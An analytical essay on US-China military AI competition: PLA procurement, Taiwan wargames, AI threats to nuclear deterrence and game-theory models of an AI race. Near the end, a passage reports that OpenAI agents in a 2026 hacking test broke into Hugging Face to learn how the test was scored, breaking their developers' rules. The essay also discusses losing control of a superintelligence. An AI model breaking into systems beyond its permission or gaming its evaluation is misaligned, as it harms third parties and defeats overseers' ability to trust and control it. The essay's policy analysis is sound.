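Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won contracts. Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. OpenAI's first Pentagon contract was worth more than a third of that total, but the comparison understates China's spending because the total excludes secret contracts.

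The PLA published 1,039 AI-related contract awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%. (McFaul and colleagues give the rise as 16%, which doesn't match their counts.) The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%.

McFaul and colleagues examined the regular suppliers, the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of these were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

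The newcomers have entered the market without displacing the established suppliers at the top. They won about three contracts each, and eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. The leading state companies were CETC, which makes military electronics, the aerospace company CASC and the arms maker NORINCO. Chinese universities with long military ties also did well.

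The requests show what the PLA hopes to do. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data, or to help commanders choose objectives and allocate resources. The small budgets and short deadlines suggest that units are buying prototypes and seeing what works, which is close to what Hegseth wants from the Pentagon.

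### What a purchase request cannot show

A request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a system, but not that a company could build it. An award shows that a company promised to build it, but the system may never have arrived, passed its tests, reached a combat unit or stayed in use. Relying on the Pentagon's announcements alone would similarly lead one to conclude, wrongly, that it had ChatGPT in December 2025.

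Comparing the two collections reveals little about how many requests failed. There are about three times as many requests as awards, but the researchers assembled the collections separately, some award notices from early 2023 are missing, and the PLA may not publish every award.

Outsiders are least likely to see the most important step, the move from testing prototypes to buying them in quantity. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that does well in a public contract may get follow-on work by private invitation. A successful prototype would therefore tend to disappear from the public record just as the PLA began to buy it in quantity. A lack of large public contracts could mean that the PLA is stuck at the experimental stage or that it has moved past it in secret.

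### Obstacles inside the PLA

The PLA has doubts about its officers. For years its newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for such weaknesses. No serving Chinese commander has led a large force in a modern war, so PLA planners have little combat experience to check the software's advice against.

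A decision aid speeds up a command only if someone is allowed to act on its advice. PLA commanders share authority with political commissars, who represent the Communist Party, and major decisions normally go through a party committee. A system that recommends a strike within seconds saves little time if the committee then takes an hour. The Party could let junior officers act on their own, but it has long been wary of doing so. It might prefer instead to use AI to give senior leaders a closer view of what every unit is doing. That would suit the PLA's habits but make its headquarters and networks more tempting targets.

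Purges have made officers' positions less secure. The Party expelled two former defence ministers in 2024, and in October 2025 it expelled a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, along with eight other senior officers. One of the ministers, Li Shangfu, had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's equipment. A purchasing officer who has seen colleagues purged over procurement may well prefer a state-owned supplier to an unknown start-up. But AI awards rose by a fifth in 2024, while the purges were under way, so the purges did not stop units from making small purchases. They may have more effect on large programmes, which need the support of generals whose positions are secure.

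Chinese experts have also published doubts about the technology. For an earlier CSET report, Sam Bresnick read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, and found defence experts who thought technical problems could prevent China from using military AI well. Such criticism is more credible than praise because experts gain little by criticising their own side. However, researchers who want funding also have a reason to point out shortcomings.

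### Is China built for adoption?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay calls China's military AI effort dangerous because "it is built for diffusion". On this view, Chinese doctrine, purchasing and military-civil fusion all push new technology into the force on a large scale, while the United States has to overcome its bureaucracy. The essay draws on the same 2,857 contracts and cites the long list of new suppliers as a sign that civilian technology can reach the PLA.

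The list supports part of that claim. More than 1,500 organisations won contracts, many of them young private companies, so the PLA is not closed to outsiders. The strong position of state-owned companies does not by itself refute the claim, because a company such as CETC already makes radars and communications equipment and may be the right one to connect a start-up's software to that equipment.

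But winning contracts is only the first step in adoption. Maven is used daily by 100,000 people, and nothing in the two collections shows a Chinese AI system used that widely. A quarter of a million dollars is enough to pay for an experiment, but not a system for a whole army. The essay describes how China's arrangements are supposed to work. They might work that well, but Hegseth's strategy was also unproven when he signed it.

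The public evidence of large-scale use is much stronger for the United States than for China, partly because American officials tend to publish their numbers and Chinese officials do not. This difference does not show that the PLA is far behind. But the evidence that the PLA fields AI faster consists of purchase notices and a theory about its institutions, which is too weak a basis for planning.

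### When it pays to field an unreliable system

In his strategy, Hegseth asks the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its makers and users intend. An imperfectly aligned system might ignore a limit it was given, or pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted.

Whether he is right depends on how much damage the errors do and who finds them. Suppose a new system gives an advantage for ten months before the enemy catches up, and is worth 10 points a month when it works perfectly. Three months of testing would reduce the loss from its errors to 1 point a month. The table compares three policies, first if the untested system would lose 4 points a month to errors and then if it would lose 12. All the numbers are illustrative.

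| Policy | Errors cost 4 a month | Errors cost 12 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Field at once and never fix it | 60 | −20 |
| Test for three months, then field | 63 | 63 |
| Field at once and fix it within three months | 81 | 57 |

When errors do little harm, the best policy is to field the system and fix it in use, as Hegseth proposes. Testing first is better when the untested system does more harm than good. Hegseth's policy also assumes that users find faults as quickly as testers would. If they don't, his policy becomes the policy in the top row.

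His approach suits office work better than targeting. If a chatbot invents a figure in a report to Congress, someone can notice and correct it, and the next version can improve. A crew that fires at the wrong building may never learn what was inside, so the mistake may not lead to a correction. An error that starts a fight with another nuclear power is too serious to average with the month's other errors.

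High accuracy in a test can also be misleading. Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 95 of the launchers but wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles, or 495, so about five out of six alerts are false. If further testing brought the false alarm rate down to 0.5%, about two-thirds of the alerts would be correct. An analyst might be better off waiting a few months for the improved system than getting the earlier one immediately, especially in a war that leaves no time to check 590 alerts.

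Some people inside the Pentagon seem to agree that weapons need more caution. In January the Pentagon began a $100 million competition for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate the orders, not control the drones, The Decoder reports. OpenAI, which took part through a partner, limited its contribution in much the same way. AISI gave a reason for such limits in December 2025, when it reported finding vulnerabilities in every AI system it had tested, as Harris and Cho note. An enemy will look for such vulnerabilities, and if a military puts the same model into every unit, every unit will have the same vulnerabilities.

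The PLA faces a harder version of this problem. It wants decision aids partly because it doubts its officers' judgement, but officers who cannot judge a situation are also less likely to notice when the software is wrong. American commanders can compare Maven's suggestions with what they have seen in Iraq, Afghanistan or Iran. Chinese commanders would have to compare the software's advice with what they have seen in exercises, which the software's designers probably learned from too.

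## What losing would cost each side

People who say their side must not come second in AI may have any of three losses in mind. The mildest is defeat in a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island of 23 million people that China claims. Both militaries plan for that war above all others. A country could also lose its nuclear deterrent or be left helpless against a rival with a decisive advantage.

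### What AI would have to do over Taiwan

Xi has told the PLA to be ready to seize Taiwan by 2027, according to Noury's (2025) account of the Pentagon's yearly report on China. In 2024 the PLA practised parts of the operation, including striking American forces in the Pacific and closing key ports (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon thinks Chinese leaders see their forces improving but remain unsure that they could take the island if the United States intervened (Focus Taiwan, 2025).

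To stop an invasion, American forces would have to sink the ships carrying troops and supplies before too many of them unloaded. Many would be civilian ferries, sailing among warships and other traffic and protected by Chinese air defences. AI could help pick out the ships worth a scarce missile and send their positions to bombers and submarines. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) describes a 2020 proposal by RAND researchers to do this with hundreds of cheap drones that would share sensor data and guide long-range missiles to the fleet. The drones would need some autonomy because of Chinese jamming.

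To invade Taiwan, China would need to find American aircraft carriers at sea and aircraft on the ground in Japan and Guam, and time its missiles to arrive in numbers too large for the defences to stop. It would also need to land an army and keep it supplied. PLA experts writing between 2020 and 2024 discussed using drones in a landing or a blockade, and even having drones replace some crewed ships and aircraft. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) concludes from these writings that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms partly to solve the problem of Taiwan.

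A frontier model could help staff on either side plan and replan such a campaign. But most of the finding and aiming depends on narrow models that can recognize a ship by radar, and on having enough drones and missiles within range.

### What the wargames found

Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) built the most detailed public wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, described in the CSIS report *The First Battle of the Next War*. They set the war in 2026 and ran the game 24 times, changing the assumptions between runs. Players with government, military and think-tank backgrounds moved more than 2,500 counters representing Chinese, American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces. Each turn simulated three and a half days, and most games simulated about three weeks. The designers used dice and tables to determine the results of combat, with rules based on past campaigns and weapons data.

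The invasion failed in most runs. The designers ran the game three times under the assumptions they considered most likely. China clearly lost two of these games, and the third ended in a stalemate that was turning against it. At least 90% of its amphibious fleet sank each time, and an average of 30,000 Chinese troops ended up stranded on about 7% of Taiwan, supplied only by air. The other side also suffered heavy losses.

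| Average losses in the three likeliest-case games | Combat aircraft | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 270 | 17 |
| Japan | 112 | 26 |
| China | 155 | 138 |

The United States lost two aircraft carriers in each of these games. Cancian and colleagues estimate that it would suffer about half as many casualties in three weeks as it did in twenty years in Iraq and Afghanistan. Mark Cancian told FlightGlobal that losses could reach 700 to 800 aircraft in pessimistic cases, such as one where the United States delays its response by a week or two.

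The designers name four conditions for defeating the invasion: Taiwan resists, the United States joins within days, US aircraft can fight from bases in Japan, and the United States has a large stock of long-range anti-ship missiles. Better AI cannot supply the first three, and could only help with the fourth by making the missile stock last longer.

The game did not model an AI gap, but some of its rules suggest where one would matter. About 90% of the American and allied aircraft lost were destroyed on the ground, so the designers found that the quality of each side's fighters in the air hardly mattered. An AI pilot that won every dogfight would therefore have changed little, though a better way of finding parked aircraft might have changed more. One proposed defence is to spread aircraft so widely over civilian airports that China has to use a missile on each aircraft. That works less well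 if Chinese software can tell an occupied parking space from an empty one.

Better-guided missiles might help the United States more than China. In the most likely case, only 5.6% of subsonic and 7.4% of supersonic anti-ship cruise missiles hit their targets. The designers also tested a hit rate of 25% for both sides, close to the historical record of 34 hits from 124 missiles fired at ships that were alert and defending themselves. The higher rate hurt China more because it had far more ships exposed. So if AI improved the accuracy of both countries' anti-ship missiles equally, it would make an invasion harder.

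Two of the game's assumptions deserve more doubt now than in 2023. The designers gave all the main forces equal competence, which excludes any advantage that better AI-assisted command might provide. They also made cyberattacks only moderately effective. American players could cut power to some Chinese ports and reduce their capacity by 20% for one turn, but could not black out eastern China. The designers chose this rule because there was little historical evidence, and models such as Mythos did not yet exist. A larger cyber effect could favour either side, depending on whose ports and bases lost power.

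### Blockades and drone swarms

China could also try to cut Taiwan off without landing. Cancian and Heginbotham ran 26 games of such a blockade, each covering 20 weeks, for a later CSIS report, *Lights Out?*. The Chinese side's methods ranged from coast guard officers stopping ships to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases. In the worse cases, Taiwan's electricity production fell to 20% of normal, which would stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

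Players on both sides of the war games were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway. Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reports that at the higher levels of fighting the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and that Chinese losses were often greater. Software that recommends responses faster could make escalation more likely, because the players escalated even when they had time to think.

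Other wargames have focused more on autonomy. The US Air Force, working alone and with outside organizations such as RAND, found that swarms of fairly cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones were decisive in defending Taiwan, according to The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, used the wargame *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) to examine whether long-range submarine drones could help the United States deter or counter a Chinese attack.

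After holding its own exercise, CNAS judged that, as of 2024, China was better placed than the United States or Taiwan to use drones in an invasion, because it already had a large and varied fleet and would be fighting close to its own territory. It also warned against relying on more inventive technology, since Ukraine kept finding new ways to use drones but Russia copied them and produced more.

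These results are compatible. The Air Force learned what a swarm could do if it were in place when the war began, while CNAS asked who could put one there. For the United States, getting a swarm into place is the harder problem, and better software solves only part of it.

### Why the stakes differ

In a war over Taiwan, China would be fighting close to home for one of the Communist Party's central aims. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that China's military currently focuses on the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula that includes Taiwan. If an invasion failed, China could lose its navy, and its leaders could then lose their positions. Cancian and colleagues think such a failure might destabilize the Party's rule.

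The United States would fight across an ocean to keep its position in Asia and the trust of its allies. The Pentagon says it seeks only to stop any country in the region from being able "to dominate us or our allies", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*. If the United States lost, Japan and the Philippines might build up their own forces, perhaps including nuclear weapons in Japan's case, or come to terms with Beijing. But China would not invade the American mainland, and an American government could survive losing the war.

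China has one advantage in a war over Taiwan, because a government that fears for its own survival may accept losses that its opponent will not. Beijing could hope that Washington would stop after losing its first carrier. But China, unlike the United States, can avoid losing an invasion by not launching one, and the Party has governed since 1949 without Taiwan. If a U.S. technical lead made an invasion look hopeless, China would lose the option of invading but nothing it now holds.

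A war over Taiwan could also take away much of the American lead in AI. The island's chip factories, which Nvidia depends on, would probably stop production even if Taiwan were successfully defended. China would lose chips as well, but American companies have more to lose because their advantage depends more on compute. Damage to the factories could set American AI back further than several years of slower research would.

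### How AI could threaten a nuclear deterrent

China protects its second-strike capability, or ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, by keeping missiles in fixed silos, on trucks and in submarines. The trucks and submarines depend on being hard to find. AI threatens them because it can search far more sensor data than human analysts can.

To destroy a missile truck, an attacker needs to know where it will be when the warhead arrives. Suppose a satellite spots a truck that then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to get there. The truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys vehicles within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 44 warheads to cover the area. But if the attacker can follow the truck until five minutes before impact and correct the warhead's aim in flight,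 the truck can move only 3.3 kilometres after it is last seen. One warhead then covers about four-fifths of the area the truck could be in.

AI could help by combining satellite pictures, radio signals and past movements into a continuous track of the missile trucks. It can also learn which valleys and tunnels a missile unit tends to use. But AI can only analyse pictures that have been taken, and a lead of some months in AI models would not give the attacker enough satellites or drones to watch the trucks almost constantly, or the warhead it would need that can change its aim.

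Submarines are harder to find because radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater. Navies listen for them instead. A model could combine sounds from many microphones on the seabed and on underwater drones, even if each sound was too faint to reveal much alone. But recordings of the target submarine, which the model would need, are scarce, and the drones would have to cover a large area of ocean. The attacker would also have to find every submarine on patrol at about the same time, because the crew of a surviving one could retaliate.

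### Why Beijing has more reason to worry

The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads at the end of 2024. Independent analysts estimate the American military stockpile at about 3,700. China has about six submarines that carry long-range nuclear missiles and the United States has fourteen, but only some of each fleet is at sea on a given day.

The table shows why the size of a force matters. It assumes that an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each weapon, and that success against one does not change the odds against another. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe either country's forces.

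| Weapons attacked | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

An attacker with such a high success rate would have more than a one in three chance of completely disarming the smallest force, but almost no chance of completely disarming the largest. Missile defences make the difference larger. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to use against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it would run out after eleven warheads. It might hope to stop the one missile left from a force of 100, but could not rely on stopping every survivor of a force several times the size of the largest in the table.

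The assumption of independence favours the defender, because a method that exposed one submarine might expose all of the same class, and an attacker inside the command network might stop every launch order at once. A cyber lead could therefore matter more to nuclear forces than a lead in image recognition, although nobody has shown publicly that AI can break into such a network.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes Chinese strategists' idea of "asymmetric strategic stability", which rests on each country being able to hurt the other even if their arsenals are unequal. A Chinese planner who holds this view has to worry about any American technology that might leave China with no surviving weapons after an attack. An American planner can be less worried about the same progress in China.

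### How weapons stay hidden

The weaker side can respond by making its weapons harder to find, harder to destroy or more numerous. In the best-known attempt to hunt mobile missiles, during the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and the sites that supported them. The US Air Force's own study of the campaign could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Iraqi crews used decoys, hid under bridges and drove away soon after firing.

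Sensors are far better now, and an AI system would probably have found some of those launchers. But decoys can improve too. If China puts three convincing decoys on the road with each real launcher, an attacker who cannot tell them apart needs four times as many warheads. The defender can also use AI to learn when satellites pass overhead and to test decoys against a recognition model.

The locations of missile silos are known, but an attacker has to strike each one hard and may not know which contain missiles. China has built more than 300 new silos since about 2020. Attacking 300 of them with two warheads each would take 600 American warheads, over a third of the warheads the United States normally deploys on missiles and at bomber bases. AI does little to reduce that number, because the silos were never hidden.

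China is also enlarging its arsenal. Warhead production has slowed since the rapid growth that began in 2020, but the Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that China is concentrating on lower-yield weapons and early counterstrike, which means launching after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Launching that early protects silo-based missiles even if the attacker can track them perfectly, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

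*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that analysts disagree about whether AI will make it possible to disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Others fear that such a system could track every submarine and launcher, or intercept every incoming missile.

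The evidence supports Fearon's view for the systems that exist now. China can increase the number of its nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike by buying trucks, concrete and warheads, without matching American AI models. Falling behind would lead to more spending and more dangerous practices rather than disarmament. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis. That would harm the country leading in AI as much as its rival.

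### The case for a decisive advantage

Some people expect trucks and concrete to stop helping once AI becomes superintelligent, meaning that it vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". That year, the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most mental work.

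If AI systems speed up their own improvement, even a small lead in time can amount to a lot of progress. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that if companies keep scaling AI, a century of technological progress in a decade is likely. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Five years of progress is a large lead, but it does not disarm anyone by itself. Three further things have to be true.

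Katzke and Futerman argue that the leap has to be sudden, because if AI ability grows gradually, other countries can build their own systems and keep up, and they will see the danger coming.

The leader also has to turn the system into military force before the rival catches up. A superintelligence might design a better submarine detector in an afternoon, but the military would still have to get thousands of them built and deployed at sea. If that took two years, a rival six months behind would have its own superintelligence, and perhaps countermeasures, long before the network was complete. Cyberattacks and software for existing weapons would take much less time, so the argument for a first-mover advantage is most plausible there. Sceptics including Fearon and Scharre point out that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

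Finally, the rival must be unable to respond in time by stealing or sabotaging the system, hiding its nuclear weapons or threatening war. For the United States, the hardest part of this condition is China's nuclear forces. Unless the United States can destroy or block nearly all of them, China can still inflict unacceptable damage in response to an attack, however capable the American system is.

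No AI system has publicly met any of these conditions. Progress in 2026 makes the first seem more plausible than it did in 2018, when Horowitz thought such a lead unlikely, but that progress is much weaker evidence about the other two.

### Why racing could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence could give a decisive advantage, but they argue that this makes a race irrational, because a country would have to get past three dangers to win.

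An American project that would end China's ability to deter the United States risks starting a war, because China would have every reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. Keeping the project secret would be difficult, since it would use enormous amounts of electricity and equipment. If security were poor, China could instead steal the work, and the American lead would disappear. China might hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

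A second danger is that the developers lose control of the system. A system strong enough to defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones. The argument also depends on a sudden leap, which would leave little time to test ways of controlling the system.

The third is that the winner's own political system fails. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, an agency or a president, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

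A government might accept all this and still race because it expects the other side to. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which would be just as bad for the United States. A government that cares only about its own survival would then race. The table shows one country's payoffs in their model of this choice (higher is better).

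| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Racing is slightly better than holding back if the rival races, but holding back is much better if the rival also holds back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

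The result depends on the 2, the value assigned to racing alone and winning. A government that rated that outcome at 9 would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too, and one that rated it at 12 would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman justify a low number by assuming that governments want security above all. Michael's goal of a "decisive and overwhelming advantage" suggests that some officials value winning for its own sake, and Qi fears that this is true of both governments.

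They also assume that a government can recognize a superintelligence project and choose not to start it. They say the United States could keep a general technological lead without one. But such a project is hard to distinguish from general technological development when the companies building ordinary commercial models are also trying to automate AI research. Still, their argument succeeds against anyone who says that superintelligence would be all-powerful and then assumes that building it first would be safe.

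### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues also list three risks of a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They have less confidence in governments' foresight than Katzke and Futerman do. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but would also make them careless about controlling it.

They cite recent evidence that control is already difficult. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the test was scored. The agents broke rules that their developers had set, though they were far from able to defeat an army. A race would leave developers less time to find out why agents break such rules.

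Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use the lead for safety. A lead of six to eight months also leaves little time to give up, particularly if a sudden leap makes every month more valuable.

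They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Its government does not talk or act in public as if it were. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. If he is right, Americans who race out of fear of a Chinese superintelligence might give Beijing its first good reason to build one. But public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and some Chinese companies say they want general intelligence.

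### Sabotaging the leader

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a different way out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country which sees a rival close to superintelligence would sabotage the project. It could start by spying, then quietly spoil the rival's training runs, attack its computers openly and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If each government knows that the other can do this, neither gains by rushing for dominance. The three writers call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

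If sabotage works, the third condition for a decisive advantage is not met, and being second is much less dangerous. A country would then need good spies and hackers more than the best model.

Nuclear deterrence, however, works by punishing an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, and nobody knows in advance which training run will produce it. A country could therefore attack too early and hit a company that might be training an AI office assistant, or attack too late, when its rival already had superintelligence.

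Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and find it hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country over an apparently harmless activity. But they allow that a government might risk nuclear war if it could clearly see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked it in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Sabotage would then be most likely when both sides were most frightened, which is a poor basis for stability. Taiwan's chip factories would be an obvious target or flashpoint.

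### What the Soviet Union lost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that military superiority gained through AI could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the American position when the Soviet Union collapsed. By then, the Soviet Union had lost the technology race in microelectronics.

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built Zelenograd, a city near Moscow, to make computer chips. Its scientists were good, but officials increasingly told them to copy American chips, and from the late 1960s the country based its main line of computers on IBM's. By the time a Soviet factory could make a copied chip reliably, American companies had usually moved on to a better one. The factories also lacked very pure materials and precise machines. Above all, they had no large consumer market. American companies sold millions of chips for calculators and computers and used the income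 to improve their chips, while Soviet factories worked mainly for the armed forces.

The lag weakened the Soviet armed forces. American missiles and bombs became more accurate as their electronics shrank, and American computers helped submarine crews pick out Soviet submarines by sound. Soviet engineers could make up for a nuclear missile's poorer accuracy with a larger warhead, but they could not do the same for a conventional bomb meant to hit a bridge. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet general staff, warned that precise conventional weapons were approaching nuclear ones in effectiveness. In 1991 an American-led coalition used such weapons to rout an Iraqi army equipped largely by the Soviet Union.

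The Soviet Union kept its nuclear deterrent despite the lag. In the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 warheads, more than the United States, which could not have attacked it without expecting devastating retaliation. The lag also did not decide the Soviet Union's largest war of the period, in Afghanistan, from which it withdrew after failing to defeat guerrillas whose technology was far worse than its own.

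The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 mainly because its economy was failing, its republics wanted independence and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had weakened the Party's control. Weak electronics hurt the economy by making factories less productive and the arms race more expensive. But central planning also held back farms and shops, as well as chip factories, and falling oil prices did further damage. Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear weapons.

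China's position is much better than the Soviet Union's was. Its AI models trail American ones by months, and it has a huge civilian market to pay for improvements. Its chip industry is more like the Soviet one, because it is further behind than its AI models and cannot buy the best foreign machines, but Huawei has millions of customers, which the Soviet chip makers in Zelenograd lacked. Even if the AI gap grew much larger, China would therefore probably lose economic growth, weapons exports and confidence that it could win a war over Taiwan before its survival was threatened.

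If the United States fell behind as the Soviet Union did, the harm would be different. It could keep its territory and its deterrent, but it has promised to defend allies thousands of kilometres away with conventional forces, and those promises depend on weapons like the ones Ogarkov envied. Weaker technology would therefore damage its alliances long before it endangered American cities.

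## Why neither side drops out, and what would let both slow down

Defence ministries are not much reassured that their country could survive in second place, because they have to plan against a rival whose intentions may change and whose programmes they can only partly see.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Each side's precautions alarm the other, even if neither means to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

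Outsiders struggle to tell defensive from offensive AI. A model that finds software flaws can be used to repair American networks or break into Chinese ones, and drones massed near Taiwan could sink an invasion fleet or protect it. It is less clear that AI makes attacking easier. Drones have made it harder for either army in Ukraine to advance, and more accurate missiles on both sides would hurt a Chinese invasion fleet more than its opponents. AI is more likely to favor attackers in cyber operations, as long as defenders are slow to install patches. The security dilemma is probably milder on the battlefield than talk of decisive advantage implies, and more dangerous in cyberspace and around nuclear forces.

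### Two games

Whether a government should hold back depends on what it thinks racing is worth. The table shows one country's payoffs in two simple games where both countries have the same payoffs. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Outcome | First game | Second game, with accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
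| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not solve it, because a government that fully believed its rival's promise would still do better by racing.

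The second game assumes that hurried systems cause accidents that harm the country using them. Suppose the rival holds back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. The two are equal when p is one half. A government that puts the chance at 40% should race (1.4 against 1.2), and one that puts it at 60% should hold back (1.8 against 1.6). Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma works the same way, but its threshold is one in nine because they value joint restraint much more highly. In such a game, good evidence that the rival is holding back can change a government's choice.

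Which game fits depends on how the software is used. If translation software makes a mistake, an army loses little, so it has no reason to wait for its rival. But a country that installed software that could launch nuclear weapons would endanger itself even if its rival never did, so it should hold back whatever the rival does. Targeting systems and cyber agents fall in between, and much depends on who suffers from their errors. An army that bombs the wrong building in another country may not bear all of the harm, while a company that loses control of its agents is harmed itself.

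Governments also make this choice repeatedly. Suppose two countries play the first game every year, and each stops holding back for good once it discovers that the other has cheated. A country that cheats gains 1 point a year until its rival finds out, then loses 1 point every year afterwards. If discovery takes a year, holding back is the better choice for a government that values next year's points at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes two years, that threshold rises to 71%. A government that expects to win decisively before anyone catches it will not care about the later years.

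### When racers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much safety competing teams give up in a race to build AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

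The model also includes "enmity", or how much each team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a rival's safe success is as good as one's own. At 1, it is as bad as the disaster. In the simplest version, where nobody knows any team's ability, even their own, every team chooses the same safety level:

safety level = spread of ability ÷ (number of teams × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, a spread of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Adding a third team raises that to 67%. If the original two teams mind losing half as much (an enmity of 0.5), both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

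An official who says that nothing would matter after a Chinese victory is describing an enmity of 1. In this model, the belief that a country must not lose helps cause the danger, because a government that could tolerate second place would have less reason to skip precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that racers take more risks when they know one another's abilities, because two racers who know they are level have the most to gain from cutting corners. Publishing more precise estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models might therefore do harm. However, their model doesn't let teams prove to each other that they are taking precautions, which would be more useful to share than information about abilities.

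The model has one prize, one winner and one possible disaster. It suits a race to superintelligence much better than competition in drones or logistics, where both countries can field working systems and keep improving them.

### What keeps the race going

Secrecy pushes planners to assume the worst, because underestimating an enemy may contribute to a defeat, while overestimating it wastes money. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the United States, but photographs could not settle a similar argument about AI software.

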